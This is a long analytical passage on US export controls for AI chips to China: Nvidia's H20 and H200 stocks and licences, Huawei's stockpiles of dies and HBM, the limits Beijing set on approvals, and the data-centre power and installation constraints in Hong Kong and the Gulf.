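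In July the government reversed course, as part of negotiations over China's exports of rare earth magnets, and assured Nvidia that licences would come soon. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, also put the stock at several hundred thousand, including a version with more memory. Against 2024 sales of about a million, the midpoint gives:

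months of cover = 650,000 ÷ 83,000 = 7.8

The full range is 7.2 to 8.4 months. In computing power, 650,000 H20s come to about 1.5 billion TPP, as much as 97,000 H100s.

The stock would have lasted nearly eight months, almost as long as the nine months Huang said it would take to restart production. At the faster sales rate of early 2025, it would have lasted only four or five months, leaving a gap of another four or five. This may be why Nvidia ordered 300,000 more chips from TSMC in late July. One of Reuters' sources said that strong Chinese demand had changed the company's mind about relying on its stockpile.

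Other evidence points to weaker demand. TrendForce's survey of suppliers found no increase in orders, and its sources still expected Nvidia to sell 900,000 to a million H20s in 2025, as originally planned. The chips sold before April and the July stock total about a million, so Nvidia could have met that plan without making any more. Meanwhile, The Information reported that Nvidia was telling customers its H20 stock was limited, which could be true even with 650,000 chips in stock if customers wanted more.

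The stock spared Chinese buyers the wait for manufacturing, but they still had to wait for the US government, which had not approved the licences when Nvidia placed its July order. Nvidia dates the first licences to August, while Fortune (2025) put them in July. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government also wanted 15% of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). Kress thought Nvidia might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s between August and October if restrictions eased. Observer expected these to come from existing stock.

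Quartz reported that Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. In November Nvidia told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialised" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*.

| Period | H20 sales to China | H20 sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
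| 27 January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | Not reported |
| 28 April to 27 July 2025 | None | About $650 million |
| August 2025 to January 2026, under licence | About $60 million | Not reported |

Nvidia's licensed sales were 1% to 3% of what Kress had thought possible for a single quarter. At the assumed prices, $60 million buys 4,000 to 5,000 H20s, which is less than 1% of the July stock and equivalent to roughly 600 to 750 H100s. Nvidia could have supplied China for months without making new chips, so production time cannot explain the low sales. Washington's delay explains the first few weeks, and weak orders under pressure from Beijing explain most of the rest.

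### Buying before a rule

Chinese buyers have reason to stock up when they expect a ban, but the evidence for how much they bought is uneven. For the October 2022 rule, the known purchases are those of individual companies. The investment fund behind DeepSeek built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, a year before the rule, which looks more like ordinary investment than stockpiling. Buyers also had little time to react, because Washington stopped sales of the A100 and H100 by letter in August 2022, weeks before it published the rule.

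Buyers had more warning in 2023. That August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule covered the A800 and came into force in November, so only the chips that arrived before then could serve as a buffer.

The largest known case is the HBM rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 2 December 2024, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China between those dates. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. Elsewhere they describe Samsung's rush as lasting a quarter, so some of the seven million may have shipped before the announcement.

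Samsung can't have made those stacks in response to the announcement, since HBM takes more than two quarters to produce. It must have had them in stock or started them by about the middle of 2024. Patel and colleagues say that the government and the press had signalled the restrictions for many months. They also say Samsung had spare memory because it had failed to get into the supply chain for Western accelerators.

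The seven million stacks alone would supply Huawei for about 14 months at its 2025 rate of production, assuming that it got them all and wasted none. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses about eight stacks, and its smaller 910B presumably uses about half as many. Based on SemiAnalysis's estimates of Huawei's output, the company needed about 5.8 million stacks in 2025.

Chinese firms have also stockpiled manufacturing equipment. The United States often exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its rules and leaves their governments to impose matching rules. According to Patel and colleagues, the matching rules come six months later or not at all, so Chinese chipmakers can order years' worth of machines in the meantime. CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM (the type of memory chip from which HBM is built), stockpiled several years' worth in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it,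 which did not happen. Production doesn't use machines up, so months of cover is a poor measure of these stocks. A factory can keep making chips with them for years if it can get spare parts and materials.

A transition period therefore affects which side ends up with the stock. The H20 requirement allowed none, and hundreds of thousands of chips stayed with Nvidia, where the US government could still decide what happened to them. The HBM rule allowed four weeks, and millions of memory stacks went to China. When a product is easy to store, a month's notice can postpone the effect of a ban by a year, although companies have legitimate reasons to ask for notice, such as signed contracts and goods in transit.

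### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei stockpiled parts, buying much of the memory while sales were still legal. Patel and colleagues report that the dies came from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and they estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two.

The same report estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These figures are uncertain. Patel and colleagues think that another reported number, 200,000, is far too low. If their estimates are right, Huawei had enough dies for about 1.45 million 910Cs and enough HBM for about 1.6 million, so the two stocks were well matched.

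| | TSMC dies | Foreign HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Total obtained | More than 2.9 million | 13 million |
| Needed for 2025 shipments | About 1.5 million | About 5.8 million |
| Cover at the 2025 rate | About 24 months | About 27 months |
| Expected to run out (SemiAnalysis) | By about June 2026 | End of 2025 |
| Domestic replacement | SMIC | CXMT |

The period each stock covers starts when Huawei began using it, so Huawei's 2024 shipments had already used part of that stock. The HBM total is for all of China, and Huawei had to share it with other Chinese chipmakers.

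A buffer like this only has to last until domestic production can take over, and Huawei's stock of TSMC dies probably did. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had trouble making Ascend dies at first, so Huawei relied on the TSMC stock through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC improved. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025. By then, running out of TSMC dies would have done Huawei little harm.

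Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs with unlimited memory. On this forecast, the HBM rule would cut Huawei's output by about 95% in 2026, after having little effect in 2025. Huawei's shipments in the rule's first year would not have shown this later effect, because they rose by 59%.

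The estimated date for the end of the HBM stock is uncertain. On the same estimates, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 needed only about eight or nine million of the 13 million stacks. The other four or five million must have gone to other Chinese chipmakers, been spoiled in packaging or stayed in storage. If Huawei still had all of them at the start of 2026, they would have lasted another eight to eleven months at the 2025 rate. Patel and colleagues also argue for tighter controls on HBM, and an imminent shortage strengthens their case, although they give enough numbers for readers to check the calculations.

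By September 2026, Chinese chipmakers were short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei had raised the quoted price of its newest accelerator, the 950DT, by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. They said Chinese chipmakers increasingly bought it on the grey market, typically at several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

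Two months later, Huawei was asking some customers to find their own HBM for its accelerators, according to an article in The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei says its newest accelerators use HBM of its own design, but has not said who makes it.

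This is consistent with Huawei's stockpile being empty or nearly empty, since a company with millions of suitable stacks in storage would be unlikely to ask its customers to find more. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because HBM was short worldwide in 2026 and prices in China would have risen even if Huawei had plenty left. The $4,000 price is also for HBM3E, whereas the 910C uses the older HBM2E, and Huawei could still have HBM2E that its newer designs can't use. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes.

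The timing is also uncertain. The 910C was still on sale in September 2026, nine months after SemiAnalysis expected the foreign memory to run out. Either the stock lasted longer than forecast or grey-market supplies replaced part of it. Prices rose most sharply in the second half of 2026, about when the four or five million unaccounted-for stacks would have run out, but the worldwide shortage could also explain the rises. SemiAnalysis seems to have been right that memory would become Huawei's main constraint, though its forecast was perhaps several months too early. The 2026 reports describe a shortage of memory but not of processors, so they don't show whether the stock of TSMC dies has run out.

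Patel and colleagues also predicted that Beijing would stop discouraging purchases of the H20 as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM. Yet Financial Express reported that in November 2026, with memory scarce and Huawei's prices rising, about 600,000 of the more powerful H200s were still held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Either Beijing thought the shortage was bearable, or it cared more about building up its own chip industry than about getting compute quickly.

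## From a change in the rules to a shipped chip: the H200 in China

President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The first chips reached a Chinese customer more than five months later, and Nvidia stopped shipping them less than a year after the announcement. A shortage of chips cannot explain the delay because, according to Reuters, Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of December, several times as many as it later sold under licence.

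### What "approved" can mean

Newspapers reported the H200 as approved for China in December, in January and again in May, and each time they meant something different.

An announcement states an intention, and a seller who shipped chips after only an announcement would break the law. A published rule may change only how officials treat licence applications, as the January rule did. A licence permits shipments up to a stated quantity, but a company can be unable to use it because a laboratory has not tested the chips or the buyer has not made a promise the rule requires.

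A chip's physical shipment need not coincide with its sale, because Nvidia records revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer, which can happen before or after the chip crosses a particular border. Import approval comes from the buyer's own government. In China, officials have told companies whether they may order and have decided whether the goods may enter the mainland.

The table counts days from the December announcement.

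| Date | Days | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | 0 | Trump announces that he will allow sales |
| End of December | 23 | Orders exceed 2 million chips, against about 700,000 in stock |
| 15 January 2026 | 38 | BIS publishes the rule |
| Mid-February | 69 | Nvidia's target for first shipments passes |
| March | 83 to 113 | Huang says Nvidia is restarting production |
| 14 May | 157 | About ten buyers have US clearance, with no deliveries |
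| 14 July | 218 | Nvidia has shipped very few |
| August | 236 to 266 | ByteDance and Tencent reportedly receive about 10,000 each |
| 25 October | 321 | Nvidia ends a quarter with $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China |
| 6 November | 333 | Reuters reports about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | 344 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping |

The first shipments therefore left between day 157 and day 218, three to five months later than Nvidia had told its customers to expect. The rule accounts for only 38 of those days.

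### The conditions in the January rule

Financial Express lists several requirements that came with case-by-case review. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. For every two chips a company supplied to American buyers for domestic use, it could send at most one to China or Macau. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and follow other compliance procedures. A third party also had to test the chips in the United States to confirm their performance and security.

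The volume cap is simple to write down:

shipments to China ≤ 0.5 × shipments to US customers

To fill Chinese orders for two million H200s, Nvidia would have to ship at least four million to American customers. Selling the 700,000 in stock would require 1.4 million American sales. If officials count each product separately, that would be hard to achieve with an ageing chip, since large American buyers had mostly moved on to Blackwell. It is unclear how close Nvidia came to the cap, but it sold so few H200s to China that the cap probably never mattered.

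The condition on American supply is easier to meet with old stock than with new production. Finished H200s in a warehouse need no more factory capacity, whereas new H200 wafers need the same family of TSMC processes as Blackwell. Nvidia told investors in August that it expected to be short of supply at least until the end of its 2028 financial year (Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026)). Any large new run of H200s for China would have raised the question of which American orders it displaced.

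Testing the chips in the United States also let Washington collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but each chip had to travel from Taiwan to the United States before going on to China, so the government could charge a tariff when it arrived. Nvidia confirmed the arrangement in its report for the quarter to July and said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* gives the government's share as 15% of revenue, but that figure matches the H20 arrangement of 2025.

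A rough calculation suggests that the tariff weakened Nvidia's incentive to make H200s for China. Reuters reported a price of about $27,000 per chip. If Nvidia earned its usual gross margin of 75%, each chip cost $6,750 to make. If customs officers valued the chip at its full sale price, the tariff added another $6,750 and cut the margin to 50%. Nvidia publishes neither number for the H200, though Kress told investors that the shipments lowered the company's overall gross margin. Selling chips that already existed was still worthwhile, but Nvidia had little reason to use scarce wafers to make more.

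### Two million orders, and what Huang said about production

Orders for more than two million chips at $27,000 each come to about $54 billion, close to the $50 billion Huang had estimated for China's whole AI market that year. But analysts estimated that a working export system would restore only $3.5 billion to $4 billion of annual revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. At the same price, that revenue equals 130,000 to 148,000 chips, or about 7% of the orders.

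The analysts came much closer. Companies that expect rationing have reason to order more than they need, and these companies did not yet know what either government would let them buy. Some that placed purchase orders early in 2026 later told Nvidia they could not complete the purchases.

Nvidia had told Chinese customers to expect the first chips by mid-February, about ten weeks after the announcement. Making an H200 from a blank wafer takes at least 17 weeks, even with the memory in stock, so Nvidia must have planned to ship chips it already had or was already making. To supply all two million, it would have needed to make another 1.3 million.

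In January, Huang said that Nvidia had started up its supply chain and that H200s were moving through the line. In March, he said that the company had licences, had orders from Chinese customers, and was restarting manufacture. It is odd that production needed restarting in March if it was already running in January.

He may have been talking about different work. Nvidia sold the H200 in other countries, so unlike the H20, it did not depend on Chinese buyers. Some of the chips could have been in packaging, testing and assembly in January, while the March statement may have referred to new wafers for Chinese orders.

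The other possibility is that Nvidia started, stopped and started again. Its accounts offer some support for this. In the six months to 26 July, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 inventory and purchase obligations, "as the demand for H200 products diminished". A purchase obligation is a commitment to a supplier, so Nvidia had promised to buy more H200 parts or capacity than it could use. The charge is consistent with Nvidia booking production when Trump opened the market and cutting back when the orders failed to turn into sales. It doesn't show whether the cut came before or after Huang's March remarks.

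In either case, the chips would have come too late to affect the first deliveries. If memory was on hand, wafers started in March would have become finished servers between about July and November. By then, Chinese buyers had taken very few of the chips Nvidia already had.

### How long Washington took over the licences

A 1995 executive order gives BIS and the other reviewing departments 90 calendar days to resolve each license application or refer it to the President. Time the applicant spends answering questions doesn't count, so difficult cases can take longer. Reuters put the average for the 2023 fiscal year at 38 days, but reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck in a backlog.

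At the 2023 average processing time, a company that applied for H200 licences on the day of the rule would have received them by about 22 February, and the 90-day limit would have fallen on 15 April. Huang said in March, between those dates, that Nvidia had licences. That is not slow for a politically sensitive chip with new conditions. But these processing times make the mid-February target look optimistic even without any obstacle in China, because Nvidia had 31 days after the rule to obtain licences, bring the chips to the United States, have them tested and send them on.

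By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that each could buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. If all ten had bought the maximum, the total would have been 750,000, slightly more than Nvidia's reported stock in December.

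Nvidia told investors that the same licences covered "small amounts". That is consistent with the 75,000 figure if it was a ceiling in the terms and the licences issued were for less. It is harder to reconcile with every buyer being licensed for the full 75,000, since the total of 750,000 H200s would sell for about $20 billion.

BIS was also reportedly under pressure to approve H200 applications faster. Faster approvals could have helped in the first weeks after the rule, but by May they could do little for the largest buyers, which already had U.S. permission and had received no chips.

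### Permission from Beijing

Chinese officials began to consider their own limits on H200 imports almost as soon as Trump had spoken. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and for what. The proposed limits would tie imports to purchases of Chinese accelerators, The Information reported, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

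In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government had not yet let companies buy the chips, because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Trump gave the same explanation in May after a summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. American officials had an interest in blaming China for the delay, but Reuters' sources also said that Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

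One of those sources added that changes on the American side had partly caused the shift, but could not say what had changed. The US conditions may therefore have mattered indirectly. A Chinese official deciding whether to let companies depend on an American chip would have noticed that each chip had to pass an American inspection, and that the US government could withdraw permission, as it had with the H20.

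Beijing eased its position in the summer. The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training models. Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running trained models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the same report, which CNA cites in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

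The various limits on the trade can be set side by side. Over any period, the number of H200s that reach Chinese buyers cannot exceed the smallest of them:

deliveries ≤ min(orders, chips available, US licences, US volume cap, Chinese approvals)

| Limit or outcome | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | More than 2,000,000 | Reuters, December 2025 |
| US licence ceiling | About 750,000 | Ten buyers at 75,000 each |
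| Stock | About 700,000 | Reuters, December 2025 |
| Chinese approvals | Possibly under 200,000 | The Information, July 2026 |
| Licensed sales to 25 October | At most about 122,000 | Nvidia's revenue at $27,000 per chip |

The sales figure combines two quarters. In the quarter to July, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of the $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue, or fewer than 33,000 chips at the reported price. The next quarter's $2.4 billion equals about 89,000 chips at the same price.

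A company that received 10,000 chips had used only 13% of its maximum US allowance. Chinese approvals were the tightest of the limits in the table, and the only one that clearly changed before sales began to rise. But they may not have been the only limit in the autumn, since Nvidia's sales were well below 200,000. Beijing could have released its approvals gradually, or The Information's upper figure could have been too high.

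Weak demand is a less convincing explanation. Prices for H200 servers on China's unofficial market roughly tripled in the year to October, which is hard to explain if companies didn't want the chips. Nvidia was probably describing the orders customers were allowed to place when it wrote of diminished demand.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion. Nvidia had reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, and less than $0.9 billion for the quarter before.

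Even if every chip from both quarters were still in Hong Kong, at least 478,000 of the 600,000 would be missing from Nvidia's reported sales. The true gap is probably larger because Chinese companies had already taken delivery of some of the chips and, as Financial Express points out, the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, not just the H200.

A lower price does not explain the gap. To sell 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, Nvidia would have had to charge $4,000 each, about 15% of the reported price, and pay the tariff itself. Sales after the quarter ended do not explain it either. Only 12 days passed between the end of the quarter and the Reuters report, and Nvidia included no licensed Hopper products in its forecast for the next quarter.

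Nvidia might still own the chips. If so, a large stock in a Hong Kong warehouse would count as inventory and add nothing to revenue until it was sold. At an assumed cost of $6,750 each, 600,000 H200s would make up about $4 billion of the $32 billion of inventory that Nvidia held at the end of July. The $0.4 billion charge would not cover a stock of that size, but it would not need to, because Nvidia can sell H200s outside China.

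This explanation has two difficulties. Nvidia said in its July-quarter report that it had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments", so most of the 600,000 would have had to move between August and early November. US export rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips would have needed licences, American testing and the 25% tariff before they arrived. It would be strange for Nvidia to pay up to $4 billion in tariffs on goods that Beijing had not agreed to admit, while telling investors to expect no such revenue from China.

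Distributors or server makers could own the chips instead. If they bought H200s in another country, Nvidia may have recorded the sales there, perhaps in an earlier year, and its figures for licensed shipments to China would not include them. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this explanation but contain no direct evidence for it, and it leaves open who obtained permission to move so many chips to Hong Kong. Reuters' sources described shipments through intermediaries and indirect routes, but only in small quantities.

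The 600,000 figure could also be wrong, or could refer to something other than chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 chips in stock in December and has since sold roughly 100,000, which leaves a number suspiciously close to this one. The sources may have been describing all the chips set aside for Chinese customers, wherever they were. This is a guess, but it requires fewer unlikely events than the alternatives, and it fits Nvidia's description of its licences as small.

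The amount of compute waiting on Beijing's decision is therefore very uncertain. If all 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong, an import approval could add 9.5 billion TPP to the mainland once data centres installed them. (Hong Kong has too little spare power to run them.) If the only chips there are from Nvidia's reported licensed sales, approval could release at most about 1.9 billion TPP.

### Nvidia stops shipping

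Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia's November forecast assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China for the quarter to January. That forecast is weaker evidence of a halt than it appears. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported that Nvidia had also left China's data-centre business out of its August forecast. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products there in the quarter, nearly a third of the amount by which revenue exceeded the $108 billion forecast. The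 new evidence in November was Kress's plain statement that shipments had ended.

The timing suggests that Nvidia stopped the sales because of legal and political risk. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before in a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's dealings with China. The US government had tightened its rules on chip exports and remote access the day before the call. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought the company was trying to reassure regulators that compliance came first.

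Another, more ordinary explanation may be that Nvidia had delivered what Beijing had approved and had nothing further to ship, so a halt cost it little. The low margins also suggest that the cost was small. Kress's statement is compatible with either motive or both.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit, but did not resolve the matter. Trump's opening remarks covered energy, Iran and farm exports, while disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

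### Which step was binding

A step is binding if removing only that step would have let more chips through. US policy was binding by that test from 8 December to 15 January, because Nvidia had chips and customers but BIS was still applying a presumption of denial.

From 15 January until some time in March at the latest, Nvidia needed licences and a way to meet their conditions. Beijing was already considering limits, so even a licence issued on the first day might have gone unused. If both governments withhold permission, neither can increase deliveries by acting alone, so it makes little sense to attribute the whole delay to one of them.

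The evidence is much clearer for the spring. By April Lutnick was attributing the lack of sales to Beijing, and by mid-May about ten buyers had US clearance but had received no chips. The need for Chinese permission remained the main constraint through July. This constraint loosened in August, when sales began in earnest, but it probably still limited the volume until October, since buyers received far fewer chips than Washington allowed.

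Since November, whether the remaining H200s can enter mainland China has depended on who owns them. Nvidia's halt blocks any chips it has not yet sold, whatever Beijing decides. Chips that already belong to a distributor or a Chinese company could enter as soon as Beijing approves them, provided their US licences remain valid.

Manufacturing did not limit shipments in any of these periods, because Nvidia's reported stock always exceeded the number of chips both governments would let through. That could have changed quickly. If Washington and Beijing had both allowed all two million chips ordered, the stock would have covered about a third of them, and the other 1.3 million would have had to compete with Blackwell and Rubin for wafers, memory and packaging.

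## From a delivered chip to compute a developer can use

In August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. A delivery of that size adds to a company's compute only gradually. If, for example, 2,000 of the chips are still in boxes two months later and another 1,000 are in testing, the company has 7,000 installed. If its chatbot service uses 4,000 of those, its researchers have 3,000 left to train a new model. Press reports nearly always give the number of chips delivered, because sellers and customs officers keep records of shipments.

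### Installation

A data centre needs power and cooling in place before it can run the chips. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip including the ordinary processors, fans and network cards. Ten thousand H200s therefore need about 12.5 megawatts (MW), plus power for cooling. Newer systems pack more power demand into each rack. A rack of 72 GB300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, draws up to 142 kilowatts, according to OKDIARIO's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships*. Engineers designed many older halls for less than 10 kilowatts a rack, so a company with enough total power may still have to rebuild the cooling.

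A new site takes a year or more to build even when funding and permits don't delay it. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that the developer Khazna enclosed two 100 MW buildings at a campus near Abu Dhabi and began fitting them out within about 12 months of the project's announcement. Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, told the newspaper that he had never seen a project of that size move so fast in about 30 years in the industry. Jasmin has a commercial interest in promoting Khazna's speed, but a year for the shell alone is still a useful lower estimate for a large site.

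Getting a grid connection can take longer than constructing a building. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect, and a new AI campus can wait years for electricity, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI avoided most of the wait for both a building and a grid connection by putting 100,000 H100s into a disused factory in Memphis and running mobile gas turbines beside it. The company says the job took 122 days.

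Once the site is ready, the remaining work takes weeks. Technicians bolt the servers into racks, connect power and coolant, and wire each accelerator into a network of switches. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs roughly 20,000 to 30,000 network cables, depending on how many layers of switches it has. One bad connection can slow a job that uses every chip.

Next, the operators burn in the cluster by running everything hot and at full load, so that weak parts fail before real work depends on them. Some failures continue afterwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. The operators therefore also have to install software that detects faults, saves progress and restarts the job.

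| Step at a ready site | Low (weeks) | High (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, power and cooling connections | 1 | 4 |
| Network cabling and set-up | 1 | 3 |
| Burn-in and repairs | 1 | 3 |
| Software and trial runs | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **3** | **12** |

These ranges are assumptions for a company that already runs Nvidia chips. Musk has said xAI began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, which is slightly less than the low total. However, xAI could have started before the whole cluster was ready. A company can overlap the steps by testing the first racks while later ones are still being shipped.

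### Chips that wait for a site

Whether a faster licence produces compute any sooner depends on which arrives last, the chips or the site:

first use = the later of chip arrival and site completion + installation time

Suppose a site will be ready in June. If the chips would arrive in September, each week cut from licensing gives the buyer another week of computing. A faster licence adds nothing if the chips would arrive in March, and officials could have taken three months longer without delaying the buyer. A buyer with several sites is less likely to have chips sitting idle, since it can send early ones to whichever data hall has room.

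American companies need no export licence for chips they use at home, yet some have had chips they could not run. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in autumn 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings, not chips, and could have chips in inventory that it could not plug in, though he did not give a number. That November, Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, with a combined capacity of nearly 100 MW, might stand empty for years because the local utility could not supply them with power.

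These cases are relevant to one argument for export controls, that a chip withheld from China becomes available to an American developer. It may, but an American company that is short of power gains little from having first claim on the chip.

### Hong Kong

Chinese regulators wanted most of each company's US-licensed H200s kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The Financial Times, which the article cites, put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, above the 75,000 that Reuters reported in May. Running 100,000 H200s takes about 125 MW. Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 MW in total, so one company's full allowance would need more than a fifth of the city's capacity.

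The 600,000 chips that Reuters' sources placed in Hong Kong would need 750 MW, more power than all those data centres have combined. Existing customers occupy much of the space. If a fifth of it were free, which is probably generous, there would be room for about 93,000 H200s. A new cluster of data centres is due in 2029, about five years after the H200 reached its first customers.

750 MW is tiny compared with mainland China's generating capacity of more than 3,000 GW, so the main obstacle there is still the missing import approval that CNA describes. Beijing could give that approval much sooner than Hong Kong could find the power. Until Beijing does, permission to buy H200s for use in Hong Kong can add only as much compute as the city can power.

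### The Gulf

The governments of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted the chips and were backing the data centers that would house them. During President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025, Nvidia agreed in Riyadh to supply 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a new state-owned AI company. In Abu Dhabi, the US and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW data center campus. Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

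The table counts days from the Abu Dhabi announcement.

| Date | Days | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | 0 | The two governments announce the campus |
| 19 November 2025 | 188 | The US Commerce Department authorises G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| 9 May 2026 | 359 | The UAE's ambassador in Washington says a first batch of advanced chips has arrived |
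| 13 August 2026 | 455 | Khazna says it will hand over capacity to customers this year |
| 27 October 2026 | 530 | The first 200 MW is still due this year, with progress unclear |

The licences took about six months, and the first chips arrived in the country within another six. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said then that the first 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Three months later, Khazna had still not handed over the buildings. If the chips were for this campus, they could not be used until the site was ready, so the months spent on licensing probably delayed its compute very little.

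That conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, Al Otaiba did not say how many chips had arrived or where they were going, and some could have gone straight into older data centres. Microsoft, which already operated in the UAE, said it had received licences in September 2025 for chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s. Second, licensing could have slowed construction if the developers withheld money until they were sure of getting chips. Jasmin's account suggests otherwise, since Khazna bought equipment early and kept hundreds of pieces in weatherproof storage on site.

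Reports have given different opening dates. In June, *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article in Khaleej Times, gave the third quarter for Stargate's first phase. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that officials expected the campus's first phase by the end of the year, but with a capacity of 500 MW rather than 200 MW. War added to the uncertainty. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in September Reuters reported that the government was reworking the 5 GW plan into a network of smaller sites. The National points out that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling.

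The generating capacity for the later phases does not yet exist either. At full load, Stargate's first gigawatt would use nearly three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres used in 2025. The country is building a solar and battery project, due in 2027 and designed to deliver 1 GW around the clock, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres.

Chips could become the limit again once the buildings open. The 35,000 GB300s in G42's announced authorisation would draw 69 MW at Nvidia's maximum rating, about a third of the campus's first 200 MW, which could support roughly 100,000. Filling the rest depends on the separate licences that American companies need for their own chips there.

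In Saudi Arabia, Humain planned to open its first sites in Riyadh and Dammam in early 2026, with up to 100 MW each. Either site could hold all 35,000 chips that Humain is authorised to receive. But planned opening dates are weak evidence that machines are running, as the planned dates in Abu Dhabi have shown.

### Why training needs a particular kind of cluster

Ten racks in ten cities have the same total processing performance as ten racks in one hall. For inference they may be almost as useful, because a copy of a model usually fits on one server or rack and the copies do not need to communicate. Training is different. The chips work on one model together, each calculating corrections from its share of the data. They then combine the corrections before the next step begins, so every chip waits for the slowest chip or link:

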